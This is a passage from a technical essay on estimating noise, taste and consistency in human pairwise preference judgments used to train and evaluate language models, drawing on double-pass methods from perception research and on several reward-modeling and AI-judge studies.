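For the invented raters, this range is 73% to 84%. The lower limit applies when the raters are certain on some pairs and the rest are ties, if a guess on a tie counts as half right. The upper limit applies when the quality gap is the same for every pair. The derivation assumes only that the two raters are equally accurate, that their errors are independent within each pair, and that they never do worse than chance, so it doesn't need a link function either.

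| Source of the rate | $A$ | Accuracy, any gaps | Accuracy, normal gaps | Noise ratio, equal gaps | Noise ratio, normal gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamberger and colleagues | 56.0% | 56.0% to 67.3% | 64.3% | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| de Langis and colleagues | 62.5% | 62.5% to 75.0% | 71.2% | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Invented example | 73.0% | 73.0% to 83.9% | 80.2% | 1.02 | 0.51 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, held-out labelers | 77.3% | 77.3% to 86.9% | 83.6% | 0.79 | 0.32 |
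| *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* | 95.0% | 95.0% to 97.4% | 96.5% | 0.26 | 0.012 |

The table uses the normal link. Agreement rates determine accuracy much better than they determine the noise ratio, especially when agreement is high. For the caption raters, estimates under the two assumptions about gaps differ by one percentage point in accuracy and by a factor of about 21 in noise.

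The same limits apply to the best score any model could get against one rater's labels. For the experts who judged research reports, that score is 79% if quality gaps are normally distributed.

Vision researchers use these limits to assess models of human perception. In the experiments of Neri (2015), in *The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching*, observers saw two brief, noisy images and chose the one that contained a faint striped pattern. Some blocks repeated their first fifty trials in shuffled order, which showed how often an observer gave the same answer twice. From that rate $x$, Neri calculated a range for the highest agreement that any model could reach with the observer, running from $x$ to $(1+\sqrt{2x-1})/2$, a result that he takes from earlier work. A simple model that compares each image with a fixed template fell within this range, so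 it predicted individual choices about as well as could be expected. (No single template model could account for all of the results together, which is the paper's main point.)

The lower end of this range is easy to mistake for the ceiling, as happened with the experts' judgments of research reports. *Modeling second-order boundary perception*, another vision study, showed five observers the same 1,000 images twice and used how often each gave the same answer both times as an upper bound on the models' performance. The better models came within about two percentage points of this bound, which is a good result but doesn't show that they captured everything predictable in the observers' choices.

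The same confusion occurs in automated essay scoring, where raters give numbers instead of choices. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) shows that agreement between two human scorers is generally lower than the ceiling for a model trained to predict their average, and that noisier scorers can widen the difference.

The error in *TASTE* is in the opposite direction. The paper describes its 74.1% figure as the accuracy of one designer against the majority of the other four, and offers it as a natural upper bound for models. But its formula divides the larger vote count by five, which inflates the figure by including the designer's own vote. Two designers agree 57.5% of the time, so a perfect predictor could match one designer on at most 69.4% of pairs, and the majority of the other four could not have reached 74.1%.

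The lower limit on accuracy requires weaker assumptions than the upper one. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that a rater's agreement with another rater can't exceed the first rater's accuracy, even if the two are unequally skilled, provided that when the second rater is wrong, the first is still more likely to give the right label than any particular wrong one. Independent errors within a pair guarantee this for raters who beat chance. A shared misconception can violate the condition. For example, if a confident tone fools both raters, they can agree on nearly everything and be right much less often.

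The lower limit also holds for more than two options. According to a lemma in *Learning to Bound the Multi-class Bayes Error* (2018), the best guess about a random draw is wrong no more often than two independent draws differ. Raters' choices among four samples can be treated as such draws. Ziegler and colleagues reported 38% agreement, so the best possible predictor of the labeler's choice would be right at least 38% of the time.

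### Agreement depends on which pairs people judge

Suppose a developer switches from comparing a strong model with a weak one to comparing two versions of the same model. The raters and instructions stay the same, but the spread of the quality gaps halves. If the gaps are normally distributed, the noise ratio rises fourfold, from 0.51 to 2.05, and $\rho$ falls from 0.66 to 0.33. Agreement drops from 73% to 60.6%, and accuracy drops from 80% to 69%. Someone who saw only the two agreement rates might well conclude that the raters had become careless.

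In the summary comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues, agreement among researchers rose from 65% on the hardest comparisons to 80% on the easiest. If the researchers were equally noisy throughout and the quality gaps were normally distributed, the spread of the gaps was about 2.3 times as large on the easiest comparisons as on the hardest.

The effect also appears outside judgments of text. In *Suprathreshold perceptual decisions constrain models of confidence*, people compared their confidence in two perceptual decisions, making each comparison five times. Their answers were least consistent when they should have been about equally confident in both decisions.

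Agreement rates are more useful for comparing raters when everyone judges the same pairs, because the gap spread is then the same for every rater. Suppose raters in one group agree with each other on 73% of the pairs, and raters in another group agree on 60.6% of the same pairs. If the gaps are normally distributed and both groups share the same underlying quality scale, the second group's noise has twice the standard deviation of the first's. This ratio can be calculated without knowing the gap spread.

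### Checking the prediction with an AI judge

Testing the identity directly requires an independent estimate of $p$ for each pair, which human preference data rarely includes. Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, used a language model instead. Their benchmark, TutorDuel, gives gpt-6-luna a written profile of a student and asks which of two tutoring answers that student would prefer. Asking repeatedly, with the answers in both orders, gives a probability that the model picks one answer over the other.

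Two of the researchers then judged 204 of the comparisons. They saw the same profile, question and answers as the AI judge, but not its choices or each other's, and they had to pick one answer. They agreed with each other on 69.6% of the comparisons. The table splits the comparisons by the probability that the judge gave to the answer it chose. The predicted agreement is how often two people would agree if each picked that answer with the same probability.

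| Judge's probability for its favorite | Comparisons | Researchers chose the favorite | Researchers agreed | Predicted agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 38 | 61.8% | 55% | 52% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 78 | 66.0% | 63% | 68% |
| 0.9 (the maximum) | 88 | 85.2% | 82% | 82% |

Agreement was 27 percentage points higher in the group where the AI judge's confidence was highest than in the group where it was lowest. If the comparisons are treated as independent, the 95% interval for that difference is about 9 to 44 points. Some pairs were therefore quite likely harder than others, for people as well as for the AI judge.

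The close match with the predictions is weaker evidence. The 55% comes from only 38 comparisons, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 39% to 71%, a range that includes pure guessing. The intervals should be even wider, because the 204 comparisons cover only 51 student-question combinations, with four comparisons each. The way the researchers estimated the judge's probabilities from a few samples also caps them at 0.9, so the method can't predict agreement above 82%.

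The judge's probabilities describe the researchers' choices poorly, too. In the middle group, the judge gave its favorite an average probability of 0.80, but the researchers chose it only 66% of the time. If they had chosen it with 66% probability on every pair, they would have agreed on 55% of pairs, but they agreed on 63%. Some of that agreement must have been on the answer the judge rejected. In all three groups, agreement was higher than the average choice rate alone would imply, as the identity predicts when choice probabilities vary within a group.

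Puech and colleagues note that the labels come from two researchers instead of real students, and that one of the two wrote the student profiles. They also chose the comparisons to cover the judge's range of confidence evenly, so the overall 69.6% depends on this mix of easy and hard pairs.

The judge matched the two researchers on 74.0% and 73.0% of comparisons, slightly more often than the researchers matched each other. Two larger models did about as well, averaging 74.5% and 74.0%. The bounds put the best possible score between 69.6% and 81.3%, so all three models might still be able to improve by several points. But the 95% interval for the researchers' agreement with each other runs from 61.8% to 77.0%, so the upper bound could be anywhere from 74% to 87%. The 204 comparisons are too few to rule out that the models have already reached the best possible score.

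## Measuring noise by repeating the same comparisons

The same agreement rate can fit many noise ratios because the quality gaps are unknown. Psychologists who study perception have an advantage because they make their own stimuli and usually know which response is correct. In the double-pass method, they show an observer the same series of stimuli twice and count how often the two responses to each stimulus match. Because the stimuli are identical both times, any change in response must come from the observer.

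Green published a paper on the consistency of auditory detection judgments in 1964. In 1988 Burgess and Colborne showed how to calculate an observer's noise from two passes through the same trials, as Diependaele, Brysbaert and Neri (2012) explain in *How Noisy is Lexical Decision?* The calculation uses the agreement between the passes and the percentage of correct responses.

### Two statistics for two unknowns

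*The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations* (Neri, 2018) describes experiments in which people saw pairs of patterns for a twentieth of a second. Each pattern had 13 vertical bars of random brightness. In the simplest version, one pattern, the target, had extra brightness added to its middle bar, and people had to pick the target. The random brightness made some trials easy and others hard, and sometimes made the wrong pattern look more like the target. Psychologists call this variation in the stimuli external noise. Internal noise is the variation in the observer's perception when the same two patterns are shown again.

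On each trial, the observer perceives a difference $D + e$ between the patterns and picks the target if it is above zero. $D$ depends only on the patterns, so it is the same in both passes. Across trials, $D$ is normally distributed with mean $\mu$, the signal strength, and standard deviation 1, which sets the unit of measurement. The internal noise $e$ takes a new value every time, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\gamma$. So $\gamma$ is the ratio of internal to external standard deviation, and $\gamma^2$ corresponds to the noise ratio $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ for varying gaps.

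The percentage of correct responses is then

$$p_c = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\gamma^2}}\right).$$

On a trial with difference $D$, the observer is right with probability $\Phi(D/\gamma)$, so agreement between the passes is

$$p_a = E\!\left[\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{D}{\gamma}\right)^2 + \left(1-\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{D}{\gamma}\right)\right)^2\right].$$

Both equations are needed to estimate $\mu$ and $\gamma$. An observer may get few trials right because the signal is weak or because internal noise is high, and a noisy observer with a strong signal can agree with themselves as often as a steady observer with a weak one. Only one combination of $\mu$ and $\gamma$ gives both the observed percentage correct and the observed agreement, and a computer can search for it.

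Suppose the invented 73% is one observer's agreement between two passes. The table shows how much the percentage correct changes the estimate.

| Percent correct | Signal strength $\mu$ | Internal noise $\gamma$ | Percent correct without internal noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.72 | 50% |
| 70% | 0.71 | 0.90 | 76% |
| 75% | 0.99 | 1.08 | 84% |
| 80% | 1.57 | 1.57 | 94% |
| 83.9% | no finite value | no finite value | 100% |

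With no signal, the second equation reduces to the arcsine formula for normally distributed gaps. At 83.9% correct, every trial must have the same difference, which is the equal-gap case. The noise is then about as large as the signal, as before, but the variation between trials is zero, so the ratio of noise to that variation is infinite.

Percent correct measures how often the observer picked the pattern that the experimenter had brightened, even when the random bars made the other pattern a better match. It therefore differs from accuracy on an underlying quality scale. An observer who is right on 75% of trials and gives the same answer on 73% of repeated trials would still be wrong on 16% if they had no internal noise.

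Some combinations of the two statistics have no solution. At 75% correct, agreement can't fall below 62.5% under the model, however noisy the observer is. In *Internal noise measures in coarse and fine motion direction discrimination tasks*, Orchard, Dakin and van Boxtel (2022) drew one curve of accuracy against consistency for each value of $\gamma$ and assigned each observer to the nearest curve. They had only 100 repeated stimuli per condition, and some observers' results fell beyond the limiting curve for infinite $\gamma$. They treated these results as dominated by internal noise and used the nearest point on that curve.

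According to Neri, the model assumes that the observer compares two overall impressions and picks the larger, has no preference for either side, and is subject to noise that acts as if it were added just before the choice. The assumption of a normal distribution matters less, because Neri found that other plausible distributions change the estimate by less than a realistic experiment could detect.

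The assumption that noise is fixed is harder to defend. Neri's observers had more internal noise when the patterns were fainter. Orchard and colleagues asked people which way a cloud of 200 dots was drifting, and varied how widely the dots' directions were scattered. Internal noise rose with the scatter, and the component that rose had a standard deviation averaging about 1.7 times that of the scatter.

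If raters' noise also grew in proportion to the spread of the quality gaps, agreement would stay at 73% for pairs with half the spread instead of falling to 60.6%. The dot experiment is only a loose analogy, though, because scattering the dots makes each display messier, while a wider range of quality gaps doesn't make any single response harder to read.

### How noisy observers are

Diependaele and colleagues report that Burgess and Colborne's observers had an average $\gamma$ of 0.75. Neri later surveyed a wide range of perceptual tasks and found an average of 1.35, with a standard deviation of 0.75 across measurements. Neri attributed the difference to the more complex tasks in the survey, since the low-level tasks averaged 0.8.

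Psychologists report $\gamma$ as a ratio of standard deviations, so the values 0.75 and 1.35 must be squared, giving about 0.56 and 1.8, before they can be compared with the noise ratios for preference data. In an experiment where observers are right 75% of the time, which is about the average in Neri's survey, a $\gamma$ of 0.75 produces 78% agreement between passes and a $\gamma$ of 1.35 produces 70%. The 73% agreement in the invented example is between the two.

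Diependaele and colleagues applied the method to language. In a lexical decision task, people see a string of letters and decide whether it is a word (BRAIN) or not (BRANK). Researchers had usually assumed that a person who knows a word will always recognise it, so only response times would be noisy. The data came from 39 people who each judged about 28,700 Dutch letter strings in 58 blocks. Block 50 repeated the 500 strings of block 1, usually several weeks and more than 20,000 judgments later.

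The participants were somewhat biased towards answering "non-word". Bias inflates agreement, because someone who always gives the same answer is perfectly consistent. Diependaele and colleagues therefore used equations by Ahumada that calculate consistency separately for words and non-words. If a person calls a share $p_0$ of the non-words "non-word", the share that they call "non-word" in both passes should be

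$$p_{00} = \int \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p_0)\sqrt{1+\gamma^2}-x}{\gamma}\right)^{\!2} \phi(x)\,dx.$$

Here $x$ is how word-like the string is, measured from the average non-word, and $\phi$ is the normal density. The term $\Phi^{-1}(p_0)\sqrt{1+\gamma^2}$ is the person's threshold for saying "word", which includes the bias. The fraction is the distance from the string to that threshold in units of internal noise. The square appears because the person has to give the same answer twice. A matching equation covers the words, and the estimate of $\gamma$ is the value that best fits both equations.

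Most participants had a $\gamma$ of around 0.6, lower than in typical perceptual experiments, probably because the strings were clearly visible and the participants knew most of the words. Participants gave the same answer both times on 83% of trials. By the same bounds that limit any rater's accuracy, the best possible model of a participant's choices would be correct between 83% and 91% of the time. Consistency was 90% for non-words but only 76% for words, and for the rarest words the estimated ceiling on accuracy was close to chance.

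Two passes are enough to estimate $\gamma$ without obvious bias, since experiments with more passes give values in the same range. Diependaele and colleagues cite an estimate by Hasan and others that the double-pass method is precise to within 10 to 20%, depending on the number of trials and observers. For a rater with 73% agreement and normally distributed gaps, reducing the standard error of the noise estimate to that level would take roughly 140 to 550 repeated pairs.

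### When there is no correct answer

Most comparisons of language model responses have no answer key, so a developer can't calculate the percent correct. The developer could add some pairs in which one response is known to be better, but one version of the method works without them.

In *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker* (Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues, 2021), French speakers heard 880 pairs of recordings of made-up words such as "bivan" and "vizou". Software had randomly altered the pitch, loudness and speed. The listeners chose the voice that sounded more certain in one session and the voice that seemed to be lying in another, a week apart. No choice was correct, because the voices were neither certain nor lying. The researchers played 10% of the pairs twice without telling the listeners.

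Goupil and colleagues used a model with no signal term, in which the stimulus-driven difference between two recordings averages zero. Its two unknowns are the internal noise and a bias towards picking the first or the second recording. They estimated both by fitting the model to the agreement rate and the share of trials on which the listener picked the first recording.

That share takes the place of percent correct in the math, so the table for 73% agreement applies here too. A listener who picks each position equally often has a $\gamma$ of 0.72, and one who picks the first recording 70% of the time has a $\gamma$ of 0.90. The biased listener must be noisier, because some of the agreement comes from the bias.

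Listeners repeated their choice on 69.9% of pairs when judging certainty and on 66.3% when judging honesty. The average noise levels were 1.05 and 1.22, similar to those in perceptual tasks with a correct answer. Putting the average agreement rates directly into the arcsine formula gives lower values, 0.84 and 1.02. The bias correction probably accounts for part of the difference. Averaging also contributes, because the conversion is steeper at low agreement rates, which makes the average of the listeners' noise levels higher than the noise level implied by their average agreement.

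Estimates for individual listeners are less reliable. With about 88 repeated pairs, one listener's agreement rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and the agreement rates for certainty had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across listeners. More than half of the variance between listeners could therefore be sampling error. Some of the variance probably reflects real differences, since the listeners who were most consistent about certainty also tended to be most consistent about honesty.

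### Repeated judgments of chatbot responses

The 68.0% repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) comes from 75 pairs of chatbot responses. If the gap between the two responses was the same in every pair, each participant picked the response they really preferred 80% of the time. The noise ratio is then 1.4 under the normal link and 1.7 under the logistic link. If the gaps were instead normally distributed, the normal-link ratio is 0.87.

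With 75 pairs, the 95% interval for agreement runs from 57% to 79%. The equal-gap ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.7 to 3.9, and the normal-gap ratio from 0.3 to 3.3. These intervals are probably too narrow, because all the judgments came from only ten people. The invented 73% is well inside the agreement interval, so we can't tell from this study whether real participants are noisier than the invented raters.

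The 73.9% rate for pairs first marked "much better" gives an equal-gap ratio of 0.96, and the 58.6% rate for pairs first marked "slightly better" gives 3.3. These ratios suggest that participants were much noisier, or the gaps much smaller, on the second group of pairs. But *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* grouped the pairs by the participants' first answers, which also contain noise.

Suppose every pair had the same gap, and participants said "much better" whenever they perceived a large enough difference. A participant who perceives a large difference is more likely to have perceived it in the right direction. If the cut-off is set so that 46 of the 75 first answers are "much better", and overall accuracy is still 80%, then 90% of the "much better" answers would be right but only 64% of the "slightly better" answers. The second judgment would be right 80% of the time in both groups, so predicted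 agreement is 74.1% for "much better" and 58.4% for "slightly better", almost exactly the observed rates.

Normally distributed gaps predict 75.4% and 56.2%, which also fits. The match is partly luck, given how small the groups are, but it shows that the difference between the groups can arise without different noise levels or different gaps.

The researchers excluded "slightly better" answers because of their low consistency, and tested their reward model on 291 "much better" judgments. They describe its 72.8% accuracy as approaching the 73.9% repeat rate, but a model's accuracy can exceed the repeat rate, just as it can exceed inter-rater agreement. In the two versions of the calculation above, a predictor based on each participant's real preferences would match 86% to 90% of the "much better" answers. The practical limit is lower because a model has no data on the individual tastes of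 new people.

Kuuramo, Saarinen and Kurki (2022), in *Forgetting in visual working memory*, used a version of the double-pass method that takes the strength of each answer into account. Their participants rated whether two patterns were definitely similar, probably similar, probably different or definitely different. The model divides the perceived difference into bands, one for each answer. If the boundaries of band $k$ are $c_{k-1}$ and $c_k$, the chance of answering $k$ in one pass and $l$ in the other, for a given stimulus-driven difference $D$, is

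$$\left[\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{c_k-D}{\gamma}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{c_{k-1}-D}{\gamma}\right)\right]\left[\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{c_l-D}{\gamma}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{c_{l-1}-D}{\gamma}\right)\right].$$

Averaging over $D$ gives the expected frequency of every pair of answers. For chatbot preferences, this method would use information that a simple agreement rate leaves out, since a change from "A much better" to "B much better" suggests more noise than a change from "A slightly better" to "B slightly better".

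The graded version would also treat ties as a separate category. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* could answer "about the same", but the 75 judgments they repeated were all strict preferences the first time. The study counted a repeat as agreement only if the participant preferred the same response both times, so a tie the second time must have counted as disagreement.

Ties could affect this result a lot, since they made up 18% of the judgments in the main dataset. If ten of the 24 disagreements were really ties, and a forced choice would have split them evenly between agreement and disagreement, agreement would have been 74.7% instead of 68.0%, and the equal-gap ratio would have fallen from 1.4 to 0.9.

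The choice of pairs probably raised agreement above what an ordinary sample would have shown. Leaving out pairs first judged "about the same" removes many of the closest ones. The researchers had also selected each participant's 15 pairs from about 100 candidates, choosing those in which using personal information made the biggest difference.

### Memory, fatigue and changes of mind

The double-pass method assumes that raters judge each pair afresh the second time. If they remember and repeat their first answers, agreement rises and the noise estimate falls. Suppose the invented 73% comes from one rater judging the same pairs twice, and the rater repeats 20% of the answers from memory. Agreement on the remaining pairs is $(0.73 - 0.20)/0.80$, or 66.3%. The equal-gap noise ratio then rises from 1.02 to 1.6, and the normal-gap ratio rises from 0.51 to 1.05.

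Memory is unlikely to inflate consistency much in perception experiments, since hardly anyone can memorise hundreds of random bar patterns or slightly altered recordings of "bivan". The lexical decision participants had seen more than 20,000 other strings in between. Chatbot responses are much easier to remember, and the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were judging answers to their own questions, some of which mentioned details of their lives. They had judged at most a few dozen pairs, and returned after only three days. The study hid their earlier choices, but they could still have remembered them. Their real consistency may therefore have been lower than 68.0%.

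Fatigue makes the second pass noisier than the first, and the method then estimates a noise level between the two. If the gaps were normally distributed and the invented rater's noise variance doubled in the second pass, agreement would drop from 73% to 69.4%. The estimated noise ratio would be 0.75, while the true ratios would be 0.51 in the first pass and 1.02 in the second.

Where correct answers exist, researchers can look for fatigue or practice effects by comparing performance between the passes. Kuuramo and colleagues found no difference in either of their experiments. Without correct answers, researchers can use three passes to calculate the noise in each pass separately, as long as the rater's underlying preferences stay the same. If $\rho_{12}$, $\rho_{13}$ and $\rho_{23}$ are the correlations between perceptions in each pair of passes, obtained from the agreement rates with the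 arcsine formula, then $\rho_{12}\rho_{13}/\rho_{23}$ is the share of the variance in the first pass that comes from the responses rather than from noise.

Participants' preferences may change between the first comparison and the repeat. One of the example queries in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* asks when to work on a presentation due the next afternoon. Three days later the presentation would be over, and a participant could sensibly prefer a different answer. That change would lower the agreement rate and be treated as noise, even if the participant was completely certain both times.

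The lexical decision data contain a small shift of this kind. By block 50, participants had become 5% more accurate on words and 2% less accurate on non-words, so they were answering "word" more often for both. They changed their answer on 24% of words. The net shift of 5 points means that at least 5 of those 24 points are changes to "word" that were not offset by changes away from it. Learning or a lower threshold for saying "word" would explain this better than random error.

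Raters' memory of their earlier answers raises agreement and real changes in their preferences lower it. These effects can offset each other, so an ordinary-looking agreement rate doesn't rule out either. Varying the delay between repeats would help separate them, because memory should have the most effect after an hour and real change after a month. Both could affect agreement after three days.

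The time between the two things being compared also affects the noise. In Kuuramo and colleagues' experiment, participants saw one pattern, waited, and then compared it with another. Lengthening the wait from half a second to four seconds raised $\gamma$ from 1.30 to 2.21 for striped patterns and from 0.94 to 1.72 for outlined shapes. A rater who reads two long responses also compares the second with a memory of the first. Longer responses may therefore increase the noise in each comparison, although the experiment tested only simple visual patterns.

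Kuuramo and colleagues couldn't get a reliable estimate from trials in which the two patterns were nearly identical. Repeating pairs of almost equal responses has the same problem. Repeats also can't reveal a stable preference that other people don't share. A rater who always picks the longer response has perfect test-retest agreement, so separating personal taste from noise requires comparing test-retest agreement with inter-rater agreement.

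## Differences between raters that are not noise, and errors they share

Estimating noise from inter-rater agreement treats stable differences in taste as random error, so the estimated comparison noise $\sigma$ can be large even when each rater always makes the same choice when shown the same pair.

To separate taste from error, suppose that rater $i$, judging a pair on occasion $t$, perceives the gap

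$$D + u_i + e_{it}.$$

$D$ is the part of the gap that all raters perceive, with variance $\tau^2$ across pairs. The personal difference $u_i$ is what rater $i$ adds to $D$ every time they see the pair, with variance $\omega^2$. The momentary noise $e_{it}$ takes a new value on each occasion, with variance $\nu^2$. All three are independent and normal with mean zero.

Two different raters have only $D$ in common, while one rater's two judgments share both $D$ and $u_i$. The correlations between perceptions are therefore

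$$\rho_{\text{inter}} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\omega^2+\nu^2}, \qquad \rho_{\text{retest}} = \frac{\tau^2+\omega^2}{\tau^2+\omega^2+\nu^2}.$$

The arcsine formula converts each agreement rate into a correlation. The shared part of the variance is $\rho_{\text{inter}}$, the personal part is $\rho_{\text{retest}} - \rho_{\text{inter}}$, and the momentary part is $1 - \rho_{\text{retest}}$.

For the invented raters, who agree with each other on 73% of pairs, $\rho_{\text{inter}}$ is 0.66. If each rater also repeated 85% of their own choices, $\rho_{\text{retest}}$ would be 0.89, and the variance would be 66% shared, 23% personal and 11% momentary. Of the noise ratio of 0.51 found earlier for normally distributed gaps, 0.35 would come from taste and 0.16 from inconsistency. If they repeated only 73% of their choices, there would be no stable differences between them.

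The split matters when deciding whether to ask the same person again or ask someone else. Asking more people averages out both kinds of variation, but repeated judgments from one person average out only the momentary noise. Even with unlimited repeats, one of these raters would pick the response that is better on the shared scale 83% of the time, compared with 80% for a single judgment.

### Seven people judging videos

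*WORLDJEN* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026) reports both rates for the same set of AI-generated videos. Six models each made a video for each of 50 prompts, which gave 750 pairs. Seven annotators cast 2,696 votes without knowing which model had made which video, and they couldn't declare a tie. On average, two annotators picked the same video 66.9% of the time. One annotator judged all 750 pairs twice and made the same choice on 673 of them (89.7%).

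These rates give correlations of 0.506 and 0.948, so about 51% of the variance is shared, 44% is stable personal difference and 5% is momentary noise. Differences in taste would then account for almost all of the variance that looks like noise between annotators.

If this is right, a model that perfectly predicted the shared part could match one annotator's votes about 75% of the time, and one that also accounted for the annotator's taste could reach 93%. For comparison, Inbasekar and colleagues fitted a single set of weights to an AI judge's scores on 16 aspects of video quality, and those weights predicted 62.6% of held-out votes.

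But the 5% comes from one person, a co-author of the study. With 750 pairs, sampling error leaves that person's momentary noise at roughly 3% to 8% of the variance, and the range is somewhat wider because the same videos appear in several pairs. The larger problem is that the other six annotators may have been much less consistent. A co-author probably knows the material better than an outsider, has thought more about what makes a video good, and may remember some of the earlier choices. The table shows how the split would change if the typical annotator had a different repeat rate.

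| Typical repeat rate | Shared | Stable personal difference | Momentary noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89.7%, as for the co-author | 51% | 44% | 5% |
| 80% | 51% | 30% | 19% |
| 73% | 51% | 15% | 34% |
| 68%, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 51% | 3% | 46% |

The repeat rate in the last row comes from the study of chatbot responses, which can't provide its own split because no two participants judged the same pairs. An ordinary-looking repeat rate like this one would nearly eliminate the personal component. The video study makes large differences in taste plausible, but establishing them would require repeat judgments from several of the other annotators.

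The shared part is also less certain than it looks. The study's Krippendorff's alpha of 0.273 would correspond to only 63.7% agreement if both options won equally often, which would reduce the shared part to 42%. The two figures could differ because of how the calculation weights annotators who judged few pairs, or because the coding of the options made one win more often.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) supports the same conclusion as the co-author's repeats. Annotators rated pairs of language model responses on a five-point scale, and later rated some pairs again with the order reversed. Every repeat was within one point of the original rating, while the correlation between different annotators' overall ratings was only 0.467. However, agreement within one point is a looser test than making the same choice twice, since two random ratings on a five-point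 scale are that close about half the time.

Stable tastes also affect how far a ranking generalises. Inbasekar and colleagues calculated the uncertainty in their ranking of the six video models by resampling votes. The intervals extend about 20 points either side, while the models' scores span about 260 points. Three of the seven annotators cast 83% of those votes. If one of them has a taste that favours a particular model, it will affect their votes on prompt after prompt, and more votes from the same person won't cancel it. The intervals therefore describe the opinion of these seven people much better than that of viewers in general.

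### Disagreement with a pattern

Repeat judgments are rare, so most of the evidence for stable differences comes from what people disagree about. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined two datasets with several annotators per pair, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless all of the judgments were ties or slight preferences. Diverging pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2.

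Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the diverging pairs and assigned causes, allowing more than one per pair. Verbosity contributed to 38% of the disagreements in the MultiPref sample and 44% in the HelpSteer2 sample. Ambiguous prompts contributed to about a fifth of the disagreements in each sample. Outright errors in a response, which an annotator might miss, contributed to 14% and 24%, respectively. They concluded that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than annotator error.

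The frequency of disagreement doesn't support this conclusion by itself. If four raters have 73% pairwise agreement and differ only through momentary noise, at least one will dissent on 47% to 50% of pairs. The causes of disagreement are more informative, but they aren't conclusive either. When one response is 356 words and the other 53, a researcher who knows that the annotators disagreed will naturally attribute the disagreement to length, even if the annotators were guessing. The direct test is whether the annotators who chose the short response here also choose short responses elsewhere.

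*PluriHarms* (2026) comes closer to that test. In this dataset of harm ratings, models tailored to individual annotators predicted their ratings better than models of the consensus did. Nobody can predict momentary noise from a person's traits or past answers, so some of the disagreement must be systematic. However, part of the gain could come from some people giving higher ratings to everything, which wouldn't affect a pairwise choice because it raises both ratings equally.

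Agreement also varied by topic in the expert judgments of research reports. Kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation but 0.348 for the arts, which corresponds to agreement of about 75% and 67%. This is plausibly because people's tastes differ more about art than about law, although the arts reports may also have been closer in quality.

Stable disagreement is a problem for standard Bradley-Terry reward models. Zhang and colleagues found that these models predicted about as strong a preference on contested pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed, even when trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority vote. The researchers therefore trained models that predict a distribution of rewards for each response, which identified contested pairs better.

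*Judging with Confidence*, a later paper, trains AI judges to predict the share of a population that would prefer one response, so a judge should answer differently for a 50/50 split than for an 80/20 split. A judge can learn this share even from pairs with one label each, if the training reward is highest on average when the judge reports the true share. Most of the labels used to train and evaluate the judges came from a language model playing randomly chosen personas, so the results are better evidence about the method than about human disagreement.

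This target avoids the three-part split. A 70% share might mean that 70% of people always prefer the response, or that everyone prefers it 70% of the time. Inter-rater agreement is 58% in both populations, but test-retest agreement is 100% in the first and 58% in the second. A developer who wants to personalise responses needs to know which population they are measuring, because people in the second all have the same preferences.

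### Preferences made up on the spot

A more basic objection to all of these models is that some raters may have no preference to measure. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback), drawing on sixty years of research on surveys and decision-making. People answer questions they have no opinion on, partly to be cooperative. They also form opinions as they answer, based on whatever the wording brings to mind, so the same treatment sounds better with a "90% survival rate" than with a "10% mortality rate".

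Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses into four types. A non-attitude is an answer with no opinion behind it. A constructed preference is one the person forms on the spot and might form differently another time. A measurement artifact comes from a confused or careless reading of the task, and a genuine preference reflects the person's values or tastes. To tell the types apart, the researchers propose checking whether answers stay consistent over time, across equivalent wordings, in both presentation orders and across related questions.

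They applied the first check to PRISM, in which people scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which someone gave identical responses to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as genuine. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

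These proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected only inconsistent cases. They also classified the cases largely by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. Someone who scores a greeting 50 one day and 100 the next may think it adequate both times and be unsure what score to give an adequate greeting. Asking raters to choose between two greetings would avoid that problem, but they might well choose at random.

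The researchers checked the effect of wording using PluriHarms, whose annotators rated how harmful it would be to answer a prompt. Among pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 and a reworded version 0. The broader finding that 36% of similar prompts received ratings at least 15 points apart is weaker evidence, because it includes prompts that differ in ways that should affect the rating.

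In the paper, removing the more inconsistent annotators flipped the majority label, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers measured inconsistency by taking the variance of an annotator's ratings of prompts on one theme, such as privacy, and dividing it by the variance expected for a random set of prompts rated by the same person. An annotator who carefully separates mild privacy questions from severe ones will therefore look less consistent than one who gives them all a 90. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so the 18.6% figure doesn't show that almost a fifth of the labels rested on unstable answers.

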